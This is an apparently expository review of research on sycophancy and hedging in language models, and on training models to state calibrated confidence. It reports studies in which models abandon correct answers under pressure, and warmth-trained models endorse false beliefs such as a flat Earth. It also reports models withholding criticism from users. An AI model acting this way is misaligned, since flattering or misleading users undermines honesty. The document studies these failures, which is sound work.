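If the model is 80% sure of B and the adviser, who is right 70% of the time, picks A, the model's confidence in B should fall to 63%. It should keep its answer but sound less sure. If it started at 60%, its confidence should fall to 39% and it should switch to A. A reasonable model therefore changes its answer more often when it was unsure to begin with.

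### Do unsure models give way more?

In *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on difficult multiple-choice questions about medicine, economics and business. They sampled up to 100 answers to each question and measured uncertainty by the entropy of the chosen options, which is 0 when the model gives the same answer every time and rises as its answers vary more. They then had the model choose from four options, suggested a fifth that was always wrong, and asked for a final decision.

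| Questions | Average switch rate, same answer every time | Average switch rate, answers varied | GPT-5.4, same answer every time | GPT-5.4, answers varied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 29.0% | 39.6% | 16.6% | 18.1% |
| Treatment | 24.5% | 35.1% | 9.8% | 16.3% |
| Economics | 10.1% | 37.6% | 5.5% | 21.9% |
| Business | 16.2% | 29.9% | 13.9% | 29.9% |

Models usually switched answers under pressure more often when their earlier answers had varied. On economics, Llama 3.3 70B switched 7.0% of the time when its earlier answers had been consistent and 77.2% of the time when they had varied. Guo and colleagues call switches by consistent models "pure sycophancy" and attribute the rest to uncertainty. They compare the first kind to conforming to keep the peace, and the second to conforming because one thinks others know better.

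The distinction is useful, but it explains less of the behaviour than the paper's title suggests. On the diagnosis questions, models gave way 31.3% of the time overall. Leaving out the uncertain cases, where the models had not been perfectly consistent, lowered the rate only to 29.0%.

"Pure sycophancy" is also too strong a label for the consistent cases. The model chose from four options before it saw the fifth, so the new option may have seemed the best of the five. Since the researchers picked the suggestion at random from the wrong options, this could happen at most about a quarter of the time. That is too low to explain why Qwen 2.5 32B switched on 48.9% of the diagnosis questions it had answered consistently, but it could explain part of many lower rates. When the researchers instead suggested the wrong option that the model had chosen most often in the earlier samples, it switched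 more often, which could be a reasonable response to a better suggestion.

Preference training can make a model repeat the same answer every time when it is right only 70% of the time, and such a model should listen to a physician. Guo and colleagues found that models generally switched answers more often when the prompt attributed the suggestion to an attending physician or a panel of senior economists than when it said "I believe". They treat this as a vulnerability, but an expert's opinion is also better evidence. On economics questions, the expert wording made GPT-5.4's switching rise more steeply with its uncertainty but did not make it switch more when it was certain, which is close to Bayesian updating. For Mistral 3.2 and Qwen 2.5, the expert wording mainly increased how often the models abandoned answers they had given every time, which looks more like deference.

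Politeness alone can't explain any of these switches, because the models had to end with a single letter and so couldn't courteously acknowledge the user's view while keeping their own.

### Too much weight on disagreement

Researchers can only judge whether a model updates by a reasonable amount if they tell it how reliable the adviser is. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) did this in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind…*, using two-option questions about the latitude of cities. A model answered, then read that another language model, with a stated accuracy between 50% and 100%, agreed or disagreed. The researchers invented the second model, so they could choose its advice freely. They measured confidence from token probabilities, mainly for Gemma 3 12B.

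Gemma's confidence changed 2.58 times as much as it should have under Bayes' rule when the advice disagreed with its answer, but only about 1.1 times as much when the advice agreed. In the earlier example, the model's confidence would fall from 80% to about 37% instead of the reasonable 63%, and the model would change an answer it should have kept.

Under reasonable updating, advice from a model with 50% accuracy on two-option questions should have no effect, because it is no better than a coin toss. Yet Gemma switched its answer more than half the time after such advice when its initial confidence was below about 77%.

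In these tests, however, Gemma could not see its first answer. When it could, as in an ordinary chat, it changed its mind after opposing advice 39% of the time instead of 85%. Seeing its own answer raised its confidence by about 21 percentage points on average, even when it received no advice. It still overreacted to disagreement, by a factor of about 2, but this error and the added confidence largely cancelled out. Its final confidence was about 9 points too high, compared with 30 points too low when the answer was hidden. When a model holds firm in one conversation and gives way in another, the balance between these two errors may have changed.

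These results don't fit the politeness explanation well. Token probabilities measure internal confidence, and politeness should change only the wording. The conversation also included no person whose feelings the model could protect. A habit of accepting users' corrections might still be responsible, if the model also accepts corrections from any other source that contradicts it. That habit would be a form of sycophancy, even though it benefits nobody here.

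Disagreement with a particular answer also seems to affect a model differently from general disapproval. In the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, critical remarks about a model's previous work slightly raised its stated confidence, as did approving and irrelevant remarks.

### Training a model to be warm

All of these experiments changed the situation without changing the model. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) changed the model itself. They took real conversations between people and chatbots and rewrote the chatbots' replies to be warmer, with more empathy and validation, while trying to keep the content the same. They then trained five models, from Llama 8B to GPT-4o, on the rewritten replies.

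The warm models made more errors than the originals on questions about trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. The researchers also added remarks that revealed a user's feelings, attitude to the model or mistaken belief.

| What the user added | Extra errors after warmth training (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| Admiration for or deference to the model | 5.2 |
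| A wrong belief | 11.0 |
| A wrong belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

The training had not generally damaged the models' knowledge, since all but the smallest did about as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics. Three of the models were also trained the same way on replies rewritten to be cold and direct, and their error rates mostly stayed the same or fell. The likely cause of the higher error rates is therefore warmth itself, or something closely tied to it in the warm replies.

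Sycophancy explains why the warm models agreed with more false beliefs, but not why they also made more errors when the user had expressed no belief. The smaller effect with deferential users fits Brown and Levinson's formula, in which speakers need to soften their words less for a listener with less power. But that difference is only modestly significant, and the researchers compared several kinds of remark, which makes a chance finding more likely.

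Ibrahim and colleagues measured errors, not stated confidence, but their work shows a distortion that counting hedges would miss. In their illustration, a user who is feeling down suggests that the Earth is flat. The original model politely corrects the mistake, while the warm one sympathizes and says, without hedging, that the user is right. The people who told a new neighbour about used cars also moved their estimates towards what the listener hoped to hear, and again tact made the speaker sound more certain.

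## How can courtesy and doubt be told apart in what a model says?

Suppose a model checks a user's essay and writes, "The date may be wrong." The wording alone doesn't show whether the model is unsure about the date or is certain and politely softening the correction. Statisticians call this an identification problem, because different causes predict the same observation.

Collecting more replies doesn't separate courtesy from doubt. A thousand replies would show how often the model hedges, but a high rate could come from frequent doubt, frequent courtesy or both. The Bayes calculation for peers and superiors worked only because it assumed how often sure speakers hedge.

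### A formula for polite speech

In *Polite Speech Emerges From Competing Social Goals*, the cognitive scientists Erica Yoon, Michael Henry Tessler, Noah Goodman and Michael Frank describe politeness with a formula. In their main example, Bob asks Ann how good his poem was. Ann's real opinion $s$ is somewhere between zero and three hearts, and each thing she could say, $w$, has a utility:

$$U(w;s) = \omega_{\text{inf}} \ln P_L(s \mid w) + \omega_{\text{soc}}\, \mathbb{E}_{P_L(s \mid w)}[V(s)] + \omega_{\text{pres}} \ln P_L(\phi \mid w) - C(w)$$

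The first term measures how well Ann's words inform Bob. $P_L(s \mid w)$ is the probability he gives to her real opinion after hearing her, so the term is highest when he can tell exactly what she thinks. The second term measures how much her words please him. $V(s)$ is the value of each opinion to Bob, here the number of hearts, and the term is the number of hearts he expects after hearing her. "Amazing" scores well on the second term whatever Ann thinks.

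The third term is about appearing well. Ann wants Bob to see a certain mix of honesty and kindness in her, which $\phi$ represents (1 is all honesty and 0 is all kindness), and the term is higher when her words lead him to infer that mix. $C(w)$ is the cost of saying more words, and the three weights $\omega$ show how much each goal matters. Ann then chooses her words with probability

$$P(w \mid s) \propto \exp\bigl(\alpha\, U(w;s)\bigr)$$

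where a larger $\alpha$ means that she picks the best option more reliably.

Bob has to work out Ann's opinion of the poem and her motives together. "It was terrible" is easy to interpret, since someone trying to be kind probably wouldn't say it. "It was amazing" could mean that she thought it was excellent or that she is being nice.

An invented example shows the effect of the weight on pleasing. A model assigns a 100% probability to a date being wrong and can write either "The date is wrong" or "The date may be wrong". The user takes the plain version to mean a 95% chance of an error and the hedged one to mean 60%. A right date has a value of 1 to the user and a wrong date has a value of 0. The weight on informing is 1, $\alpha$ is 5, and the last two terms are the same for both sentences, so they cancel out.

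| Weight on pleasing | Utility of "is wrong" | Utility of "may be wrong" | Chance of writing "may be wrong" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.05 | −0.51 | 9% |
| 1 | 0.00 | −0.11 | 37% |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.29 | 77% |

The model is equally certain in every row. The original formula assumes that speakers know their own opinion, but averaging the informing term over what the speaker believes extends it to speakers who have doubts. With this extension, a blunt model, which puts no weight on pleasing, also writes "may be wrong" about 77% of the time when it is about 72% sure that the date is wrong.

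More generally, if $q$ is the model's confidence that the date is wrong, the hedge has an advantage over the plain statement of

$$-0.46 + 0.35\,\omega_{\text{soc}} + 2.54\,(1-q)$$

Counting hedges can show this total at best, not how much of it comes from courtesy (the middle term) and how much from doubt (the last term). To separate the two, researchers have to vary one while holding the other fixed, or find another way to measure $q$.

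Yoon and colleagues avoided the problem by telling people what Ann thought. They asked 202 Americans to choose which of eight phrases, such as "was bad" and "wasn't terrible", she would say, and estimated the weights from their choices. The weights add up to one, apart from rounding.

| Ann's goal | Informing | Pleasing | Appearing well | $\phi$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To be informative | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.62 | 0.49 |
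| To be kind | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| To be both | 0.36 | 0.11 | 0.54 | 0.36 |

The wish to appear well had the largest weight for every goal, although the instructions never mentioned it. Without that term, the formula couldn't reproduce people's strong preference for "wasn't terrible" and "wasn't bad" when Ann wanted to be both kind and informative about an awful performance. So people may soften their words more to look both kind and honest than to please the listener, and the invented case leaves out the wish to look that way.

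### Fitting the formula to language models

In *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) estimated the same weights for models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, using the same scenes with a scale of one to five stars. They also asked each model which phrases were true of which ratings, so that the results wouldn't depend on what the phrases mean to people.

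Models that reasoned before answering had a $\phi$ about 0.2 higher than models that didn't, so their choices were closer to those of a speaker who wants to seem honest. Instructions to be informative or kind shifted the models' weights in the expected directions, but by much more than they shifted people's. When models were told to make someone feel good, $\phi$ fell sharply and the weight on appearing well rose, while the weights on informing and on actually pleasing were low. Murthy and colleagues suggest that this pattern is characteristic of sycophancy, but they haven't tested this on models deliberately trained to be sycophantic.

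The researchers also tracked how the weights changed during preference training, using two small open models, two sets of feedback and two training methods. The weights changed most in the first quarter of training. Feedback that emphasized harmlessness and helpfulness produced a higher weight on pleasing than feedback that emphasized truthfulness and following instructions, but the choice of starting model seemed to matter more than the feedback. They link this to pretraining, though both starting models had already been instruction-tuned, which could also explain the difference.

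The estimated weights predicted held-out choices better than random weights did, with a mean squared error of 0.03 against 0.06. Random weights are a fairly weak baseline, and the list of eight phrases is a more serious limit. When Zhao and Hawkins let people and models write their own feedback on such scenes, only 35 of 1,248 replies softened a judgment with a phrase like "wasn't terrible". The scenes also state the speaker's opinion, so the weights describe how a model softens a known judgment. We can't use them to determine whether a "may" in an ordinary answer expresses doubt.

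### Changing the listener

One practical test is to ask the same question on behalf of different people, as in the experiments with bosses and monarchs. In the formula, a new listener should change the weights but not $q$, so any change in hedging would come from courtesy. The test fails if the listener also changes the model's answer or its internal confidence, so researchers have to check both.

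*Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (Li, Menon and colleagues, 2026) shows how often models change their answer when a story about somebody else is presented as the user's own. The study used 200 posts from r/AmItheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Seven models first judged each post as a story about somebody else, then replied to it as a message from the user.

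When the models had blamed the narrator, they withheld that judgment from the user 27.7% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) to 46.3% (Llama 3.3 70B) of the time. Changes in the other direction were rare. Counting hedges would miss much of this, because a sympathetic reply that never mentions the user's fault may contain no hedges.

However, the prompts differed in more than the listener. One asked for an evaluation of the narrator's actions, while the other gave only the post. A reply that took no position also counted as not blaming the user. Some models may therefore have responded to the post as casual conversation, which isn't quite the same as hiding a judgment.

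A second comparison avoids this difference, because the post came from the user both times and only the user's recent mood changed. Telling Gemini 2.5 Flash about the user's mood raised its rate of withheld judgments by 17 to 25 percentage points. Across the models, loneliness and distress had the largest effects. This is good evidence that the user's feelings affect the reply, but of sycophancy more than of polite hedging. A test of hedging alone would compare how sure the replies sound only in pairs with the same verdict.

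### Comparing words with repeated answers and numbers

Another approach is to estimate the model's doubt separately. If a model writes "may be wrong" but identifies the same error in all 20 repeated answers, doubt is an unlikely reason for the "may". But researchers also need to know what the model's "may" usually means, which depends on the task. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan used the average internal confidence for each uncertainty marker on one set of questions to predict the model's internal confidence on others. The average error was 0.08 to 0.16 on new questions from the same task and 0.12 to 0.29 on other tasks. A test for politeness should therefore compare hedges within a single task.

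An easier method is to ask the model for the probability of an error. If it says someone's work "may be wrong" but puts that probability at 98%, it is probably being tactful. If the number is low as well, the doubt could be real, but politeness could also have lowered the number.

*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) gives a reason to suspect this. Language models answered a question and rated their confidence before learning that they could either show the answer to an imaginary user or say "I don't know". In four models that didn't reason before answering, token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.80. The AUROC for the ratings was only 0.51 to 0.68, whether the models chose a label or gave a number.

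The ratings predicted whether a model would stand by its answer better than they predicted whether the answer was correct. The median difference in AUROC was 0.13 for labels and 0.20 for numbers, but close to zero for token probabilities. Kumaran concludes that a rating mostly expresses readiness to commit to an answer. If courtesy makes a model less ready to commit, it could lower the confidence expressed in both the words and the number, and comparing them would not show whether the cause was courtesy or doubt.

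*CogBattery* (2026), which compared language models with people on psychological tasks, similarly found that most models' confidence ratings separated right from wrong answers less well than people's ratings did. The models' token probabilities did about as well as people's ratings. Where token probabilities are available, they are therefore a better check on a hedge than a confidence rating the model writes.

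### Choices that carry a cost

People who are only being modest should still accept a bet they expect to win. Yamagishi's Japanese students did something like this when a bonus led them to rate themselves above average. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, gave language models a comparable choice. The scoring worked as in Ghosh and colleagues' answer-or-pass test, except that the penalty for a wrong answer, $\lambda$, varied. A model should answer only if its confidence is at least $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$, which is 91% for a penalty of 10 points. If a model hedged an answer but still risked the penalty, the hedge may have been only polite.

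Dismissing a model's stated doubt as courtesy because it answered anyway would usually be wrong, since the models tested almost never declined to answer, even when a mistake lost them 100 points. On a set of very hard questions, GPT-5 mini's average stated confidence was 67%. At penalties of 10 or more, its choice to answer or decline matched its stated confidence only 25.6% of the time. If the researchers had used its stated confidence to decide when it should answer, its average score, divided by the size of the penalty, would have risen from −0.54 to −0.09. Its stated confidence therefore contained information about its doubt that its choices didn't.

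Models sometimes act on their confidence. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, found that GPT-4o declined 56.6% of questions when it had the option, and declined more often when its token probabilities were less certain. It was equally likely to answer or decline at a confidence of about 77%. The researchers also changed internal activity linked to confidence in Gemma 3 27B, which declined 66.5% of questions when they lowered confidence most and 7.0% when they raised it most. This is strong evidence that confidence affected whether the model answered.

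But their prompt warned that some questions might have no correct answer and told the models that it was better to be safe than sorry. The researchers also left out a Llama model because it declined to answer only 4% of the time. Before using a model's choices to judge its hedges, one should check that, with the prompt being used, the model declines more often when it is less certain.

Bets of different sizes can reveal more than a yes-or-no choice. Todasco (2025), in *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy*, had three models bet invented coins on whether other models would answer mathematics and logic questions correctly. Bets of at least 40,000 coins were right about 99% of the time, and bets below 1,000 coins about 74%. The models were predicting other models' accuracy, which may be easier to do frankly than judging their own work. In *CogBattery*, some models made the same wager every time, mostly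 because they favored one of the response labels. Swapping the labels between questions would expose that problem.

### First-person and impersonal hedges

The kind of hedge might also help separate courtesy from doubt. *Training LLMs to Recognize Hedges in Spontaneous Narratives* (2024) describes a distinction that Prince and colleagues drew in 1982 between approximators, such as "sort of", which make the claim itself less exact, and shields, such as "I think", which change how far the speaker is committed to it. A speaker can be completely certain that "the treaty dates from around 1850", so it would be a mistake to count the approximator "around" as a sign of low confidence.

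Some hedges that show how committed a speaker is to a claim present it as an opinion. For example, "I think the date is wrong" leaves the user free to disagree. Others describe a problem with the evidence, such as "The sources give different dates", which the user can check. If politeness affects a model's hedging, addressing a superior should increase its use of "I think" more than its remarks about sources. A harder question should increase both.

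The distinction can't show whether a particular hedge expresses courtesy or doubt. "I think" is also the most common way to express real doubt, and scientists use impersonal phrases such as "these results suggest" partly out of courtesy. Kim and colleagues' experiment with the two kinds doesn't help, because the researchers, not the model, chose the hedges. *Saying More Than They Know* (2026) points out that research on detecting hedges doesn't treat performed hesitancy and genuine doubt as separate categories, so a standard hedge detector will count them together.

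### Changing the tone and keeping the verdict

Researchers can also rewrite only the tone of a finished answer. If a measure of sycophancy or doubt changes when the conclusion hasn't, the measure is responding to manners. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (Isley, Gaebler and colleagues, September 2026) gives the fullest example.

Conversational receptiveness means using language that shows a willingness to engage with a view one disagrees with. "I can see why you were annoyed, but you were in the wrong" is receptive, although it still tells the person they were wrong. Researchers studying it suspected that common tests for social sycophancy, such as those for excessive validation and praise, would penalize replies like this.

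The researchers took posts from r/AmItheAsshole whose top comment blamed the poster, and compared those comments with replies from four models. They scored social sycophancy by counting how many of four signs were present: validating the user, giving advice indirectly, accepting the user's framing and being positive. To score receptiveness, they had an AI judge rate ten features of each reply, and weighted the features to match human ratings of 2,860 other texts. These scores correlated with human ratings at 0.48, so they are a rough measure.

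Among replies that blamed the poster, social sycophancy and receptiveness correlated at 0.64. Some of this correlation is by definition, because both concepts include validation and positivity. In a more informative experiment, GPT-5.6 Terra rewrote the human comments to be more receptive while keeping their verdicts. Receptiveness rose by 1.50 standard deviations and 97.9% of the verdicts stayed the same, but the rewritten comments scored much higher for social sycophancy. Training a model to lower that score could therefore make it ruder without making its judgment more independent.

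The 97.9% figure doesn't show whether the rewrites preserved confidence, because the AI judge that checked the verdicts ignored changes in hedging and counted a softer version of "you're in the wrong" as the same verdict. A rewrite could therefore turn a firm judgment into a tentative one and still pass. Testing whether tone alters stated confidence would also require asking readers how sure the writer seems before and after the rewrite.

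### Do people want the gentler version?

Isley and colleagues then asked 200 people to judge five pairs of replies each. Each pair contained an original reply and a more receptive version that reached the same verdict.

| Rating of the receptive version compared with the original | Human comments | Model replies |
|---|---|---|
| Quality (seven-point scale) | +1.50 | +0.13 |
| Poster more likely to listen (−2 to +2) | +1.00 | +0.24 |
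| Would rather ask this writer for advice (−2 to +2) | +0.99 | +0.20 |

People who thought the poster was in the wrong also preferred the receptive versions, so sympathy for the poster doesn't explain the result. The gains were much smaller for model replies, probably because those were already more receptive than the typical Reddit comment. The participants were onlookers guessing how the poster would react. The rewrites may also have been more fluent than the originals.

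### Deciding first and choosing the tone afterwards

Asking a model for a gentler tone can change its verdict. To measure this, Isley and colleagues gave models each story twice, once in the user's own words and once as a story about "Person A". A pair scored 1 if the model blamed the user less than Person A, 0 if it blamed the user more, and ½ if the verdicts matched. An average of 0.5 means no overall bias towards the user.

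They tried two ways of making replies more receptive. In the first, they told the model to be receptive. In the second, they had the model write its normal reply, then revise the tone while keeping its original judgment.

| Model | Normal replies | Told to be receptive | Judgment first, then tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.50 |

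A score of 0.56 means that verdicts favouring the user outnumbered those favouring Person A by 12% of all pairs. Settling the judgment first almost removed this effect but still raised receptiveness by 1.4 standard deviations for Claude and 2.1 for Gemini. The method separates what a model concludes from how it speaks to the user, which can't be done from a single finished sentence.

The normal replies show much less bias than Li and colleagues' results would suggest. The models are newer, and Isley and colleagues compared the blame in two replies directly instead of counting every noncommittal reply as a change of verdict. Their comparison could also miss some softening. In one of their examples, a reply that called Person A only "slightly" wrong counted as matching one that blamed the user outright.

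### Hedging as part of good disagreement

Hedging was one of the features that made replies more receptive in this study. Removing every hedge that doesn't express doubt would make a model's confidence easier to read, but might make its criticism harder to accept.

Features other than hedging can also convey receptiveness. Each feature was rated from 0 to 4. One extra point of hedging raised the receptiveness score by 0.107, compared with 0.130 for acknowledging the other person's view and 0.179 for inviting them to say more. An extra point of hostility lowered the score by 0.351, which is more than three extra points of hedging would add. On these figures, a model could drop its polite hedges and still disagree graciously by acknowledging the user's view. But the rewrites changed many features at once, so the preference experiment can't show how much people would miss the hedges.

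## Can a model be trained to be courteous and still state its confidence honestly?

Preference training alone won't teach a model to be tactful without understating its confidence, because raters who dislike hedges may penalize honest doubt as well as needless modesty. Developers can instead reward a model for stating confidence that matches how often it is right.

### Why modesty costs points

A scoring rule grades a stated probability against what happened. It is proper if forecasters can expect their best score by stating the probability they really believe. The Brier score, which squares the gap between forecast and outcome, is proper. If a model believes its answer has a chance $p$ of being right but reports $q$, its expected penalty is

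$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = p(1-p) + (q-p)^2$$

The last term is the added penalty for misreporting. If a model's confidence is 0.9 and it reports 0.9, its expected penalty is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.09. If it reports a more modest 0.7, its expected penalty is 0.9 × 0.09 + 0.1 × 0.49 = 0.13. The extra 0.04 is the square of the 0.2 gap between its confidence and its report. Overstatement is penalized equally, so a model whose confidence is 0.7 also adds 0.04 to its expected penalty by reporting 0.9.

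However, understating confidence by 0.05 lowers the expected score by only 0.0025, so a competing reward could easily outweigh the penalty. Suppose raters add $b$ points for each unit of confidence the model holds back. The best report is then $p - b/2$, and with $b = 0.1$ the model would understate by 0.05. A proper scoring rule therefore limits polite understatement but doesn't eliminate it when other rewards favour it.

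Training compares the model's stated confidence with real outcomes, not with its internal confidence. The reward therefore makes stated confidence calibrated, but makes it faithful to the internal confidence only if that is accurate too.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model this way. It wrote an answer, analysed its uncertainty and gave a confidence $q$. Its reward was

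$$R = c - (q - c)^2$$

where $c$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A model that reports honestly expects a reward of $p^2$, so it does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

Not every proper rule has this property. With a logarithmic penalty instead of the Brier penalty, an honest model with a 50% chance of being right would score 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average. It could score 0 by giving an answer that was certain to be wrong and reporting zero confidence in it.

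The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each of which requires facts from two paragraphs. They had removed one or both of those paragraphs for two-thirds of the questions. They also tested the model on six other question sets.

| Reward | Accuracy, HotpotQA | ECE, HotpotQA | AUROC, HotpotQA | ECE, other sets | AUROC, other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
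| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Correctness and Brier | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The Brier reward barely reduced accuracy. Besides lowering the model's confidence, it made the stated numbers better at separating right answers from wrong ones, as the rise in AUROC shows. On HotpotQA, the token probabilities of the model trained only for correctness had an AUROC of 0.72, although its stated confidence was no better than chance. Its token probabilities therefore contained useful information about its reliability that was missing from its stated confidence.

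Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, used a reward that looks different but is algebraically the same. The share of wrong answers with a stated confidence above 0.5 fell from 88.5% to 3.2%, and accuracy rose slightly. The training barely changed the model's internal representations at the point where it stated its confidence. The researchers conclude that the training mostly sharpened a signal the model already had. If so, developers can correct how a model turns its internal confidence into stated confidence, which is the step politeness would affect, without changing much else.

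These rewards score only the number, so a model could write "you may have the date wrong" and then report 0.97 confidence without a penalty for the "may". This lets the model be tactful, but someone who reads only the sentence still can't tell how confident it is.

### Correcting a reward model's taste for confidence

Most preference training covers requests with no answer key, so developers can't always check a model's confidence against the truth. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) looked for a correction that doesn't need an answer key. They took pairs of responses, one of which people had preferred, and attached random confidence scores. Reward models consistently favoured a response with a high score over the same response with a low score, even if people had rejected that response.

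One of their corrections retrains the reward model. It sees each preferred response with a high and a low confidence score and learns to favour the high one, then learns the opposite for rejected responses. The other correction leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its output during training:

$$r = \hat{r} + w\,(\hat{r} - \bar{r})(s - 0.5)$$

Here $\hat{r}$ is the score of the response without its confidence statement, $\bar{r}$ is a running average of recent scores, $s$ is the stated confidence from 0 to 1, and $w$ is 2. Suppose the average is 1. A response that scores 2 gets 2.8 if the model stated 90% confidence and 2.2 if it stated 60%. A response that scores 0 gets −0.8 at 90% confidence but 0.6 at 20%.

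This adjustment penalizes modesty about good answers, but it isn't a proper scoring rule. Because it is linear in $s$, a model that expects to beat the average even slightly does best by stating 100%, and it loses points for stating 70% whether that figure is honest or just polite.

The table shows results for Llama 3 8B answering science questions (SciQ) and common-sense questions (CommonsenseQA) without writing out its reasoning.

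| Training | ECE, SciQ | AUROC, SciQ | ECE, CommonsenseQA | AUROC, CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 0.093 | 0.61 | 0.208 | 0.59 |
| Ordinary preference training | 0.068 | 0.65 | 0.173 | 0.58 |
| Retrained reward model | 0.027 | 0.61 | 0.121 | 0.56 |
| Adjusted scores | 0.032 | 0.59 | 0.046 | 0.58 |

Both corrections clearly reduced calibration error, with little change in accuracy or in scores on general tests of conversation. But AUROC did not improve on either set of questions, so the model's stated confidence was closer to its actual accuracy overall but no better at separating right answers from wrong ones. On school mathematics problems, the model was right only about 11% of the time when it had to answer directly, and its calibration error stayed above 0.80 with either correction. Leng and colleagues removed some of the reward for overconfidence,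 but the model still needs a training incentive to distinguish its good answers from its bad ones.

### A marker with no polite use

In a second experiment, Guo and colleagues told a model to write a special machine-readable marker whenever it was unsure of a fact during its reasoning. People don't use such markers to be tactful. The model was rewarded as follows:

| Answer | Without the marker | With the marker |
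|---|---|---|
| Correct | 5 | 3.5 |
| Wrong | −2 | 0 |

If the chance of being right is $p$, an unmarked answer earns $5p - 2(1-p) = 7p - 2$ on average, and a marked one earns $3.5p$. Marking pays when

$$3.5p > 7p - 2, \quad \text{or} \quad p < \frac{2}{3.5} \approx 0.57$$

At 90% confidence, a model's expected score is 4.3 points without the marker and 3.15 with it, so marking the answer out of modesty lowers the expected score by 1.15 points. At 30% confidence, marking the answer raises it from 0.1 to 1.05.

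Developers can choose a different threshold by changing the rewards. If the penalty for an unmarked error were 6 points instead of 2, the model would score higher on average by marking answers in which its confidence is below 80%. That threshold might suit a medical assistant. But the marker is the same at 55% confidence as at 5%, and a reader has to know the threshold to interpret it.

Across six sets of factual questions, the share of wrong answers that came with a marker rose from 38.0% to 58.7% after training, so about four in ten errors still had none. Accuracy rose from 17.7% to 28.5%, but better reasoning may explain little of that gain. The original model finished with a proper answer line only 58.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% for the trained model. If every unfinished response counted as wrong, the original model was right in about 30% of the responses it finished.

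The marker is most useful to other software. A program that searched for documents only when the trained model signalled doubt got 40.9% of answers exactly right, while one that searched for every question got 28.4%. Some of that gain may come from the model's extra training. Guo and colleagues tested only factual questions, and they note that longer tasks may need several kinds of marker.

### Training with ordinary words

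People who chat with a model read its sentences, so other researchers have tried to make the wording match the model's confidence. They have to decide how sure each hedge sounds and which readers to judge that by.

*Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024) defines the goal by its effect on a reader. A model writes a paragraph, and the reader uses it to assign probabilities to the possible answers to a related question. The model is linguistically calibrated if those probabilities are calibrated. This definition doesn't require a dictionary of hedges, because it depends on what the reader concludes from the whole text.

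Training began with Llama 2 7B writing many paragraphs on the same topic. Another model summarized them, expressing confidence in each claim based on the share of paragraphs that made it, and Llama learned to write like the summaries. In the next stage, a simulated reader used each paragraph Llama wrote to forecast the answer to a question. Llama's reward was the logarithm of the probability that the reader gave to the correct answer.

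Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model assigns one a 90% probability. If a plain statement left the reader 90% confident in that answer, the model would score −0.33 on average. If a polite "perhaps" lowered the reader's confidence to 60%, the average score would fall to −0.55. But if the reader recognized the "perhaps" as courtesy and stayed at 90%, the average score would remain −0.33. This approach therefore penalizes polite conventions only when they mislead readers.

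Readers of the trained model's paragraphs made much better calibrated forecasts than readers of paragraphs from models trained only to be factual, with similar or better accuracy. This held for both human and simulated readers, and also for biographies, which the model had not been trained to write.

Frequent statements of confidence can make the prose laborious. In a biography of the racing car designer Rory Byrne, six of the seven sentences stated how sure the model was. In one, the model wrote that it was uncertain whether Byrne was born in Ireland or Scotland. He was born in South Africa, so even honest-sounding doubt can point the reader to the wrong possibilities.

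*MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) used prompts instead of training. One model wrote instructions encouraging another to reflect on its confidence and express it naturally, and the researchers used these as a standing prompt. The prompts raised faithfulness, the match between a model's wording and its internal confidence, by up to 61%. In 83% of comparisons, human judges preferred the results to those of a simple request for uncertainty. The researchers also found that methods designed to match confidence to accuracy could make wording less faithful, so developers who want both properties need to check for each.

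Gemini 2.0 Flash scored how decisive each answer sounded. On 300 short answers with added hedges, its scores had a correlation of 0.67 with people's ratings of those hedges, compared with 0.21 for the scoring method from the earlier study by Yona and colleagues. The lower correlation makes that study's scores for hedged answers less certain, but it doesn't affect its finding that models didn't hedge at all when given a plain request.

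### Rewriting an answer to match its measured confidence

Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, leave the model unchanged and edit its answers. In the version that worked best, they sample 20 answers and take the share that agree as a measure of confidence, $\mu$. They then correct this using questions with known answers:

$$\mu' = \sigma\bigl(w \cdot \text{logit}(\mu) + b\bigr), \qquad \text{logit}(\mu) = \ln\frac{\mu}{1-\mu}$$

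The function $\sigma$ turns the result back into a probability, and the researchers fit $w$ and $b$ to the model's record of right and wrong answers. If $w$ were 0.5 and $b$ were −0.4, for example, an agreement of 95% would become a confidence of about 75%. A program then looks up the five hedges whose usual strength is closest to that confidence, and another model rewrites the answer with them as a guide.

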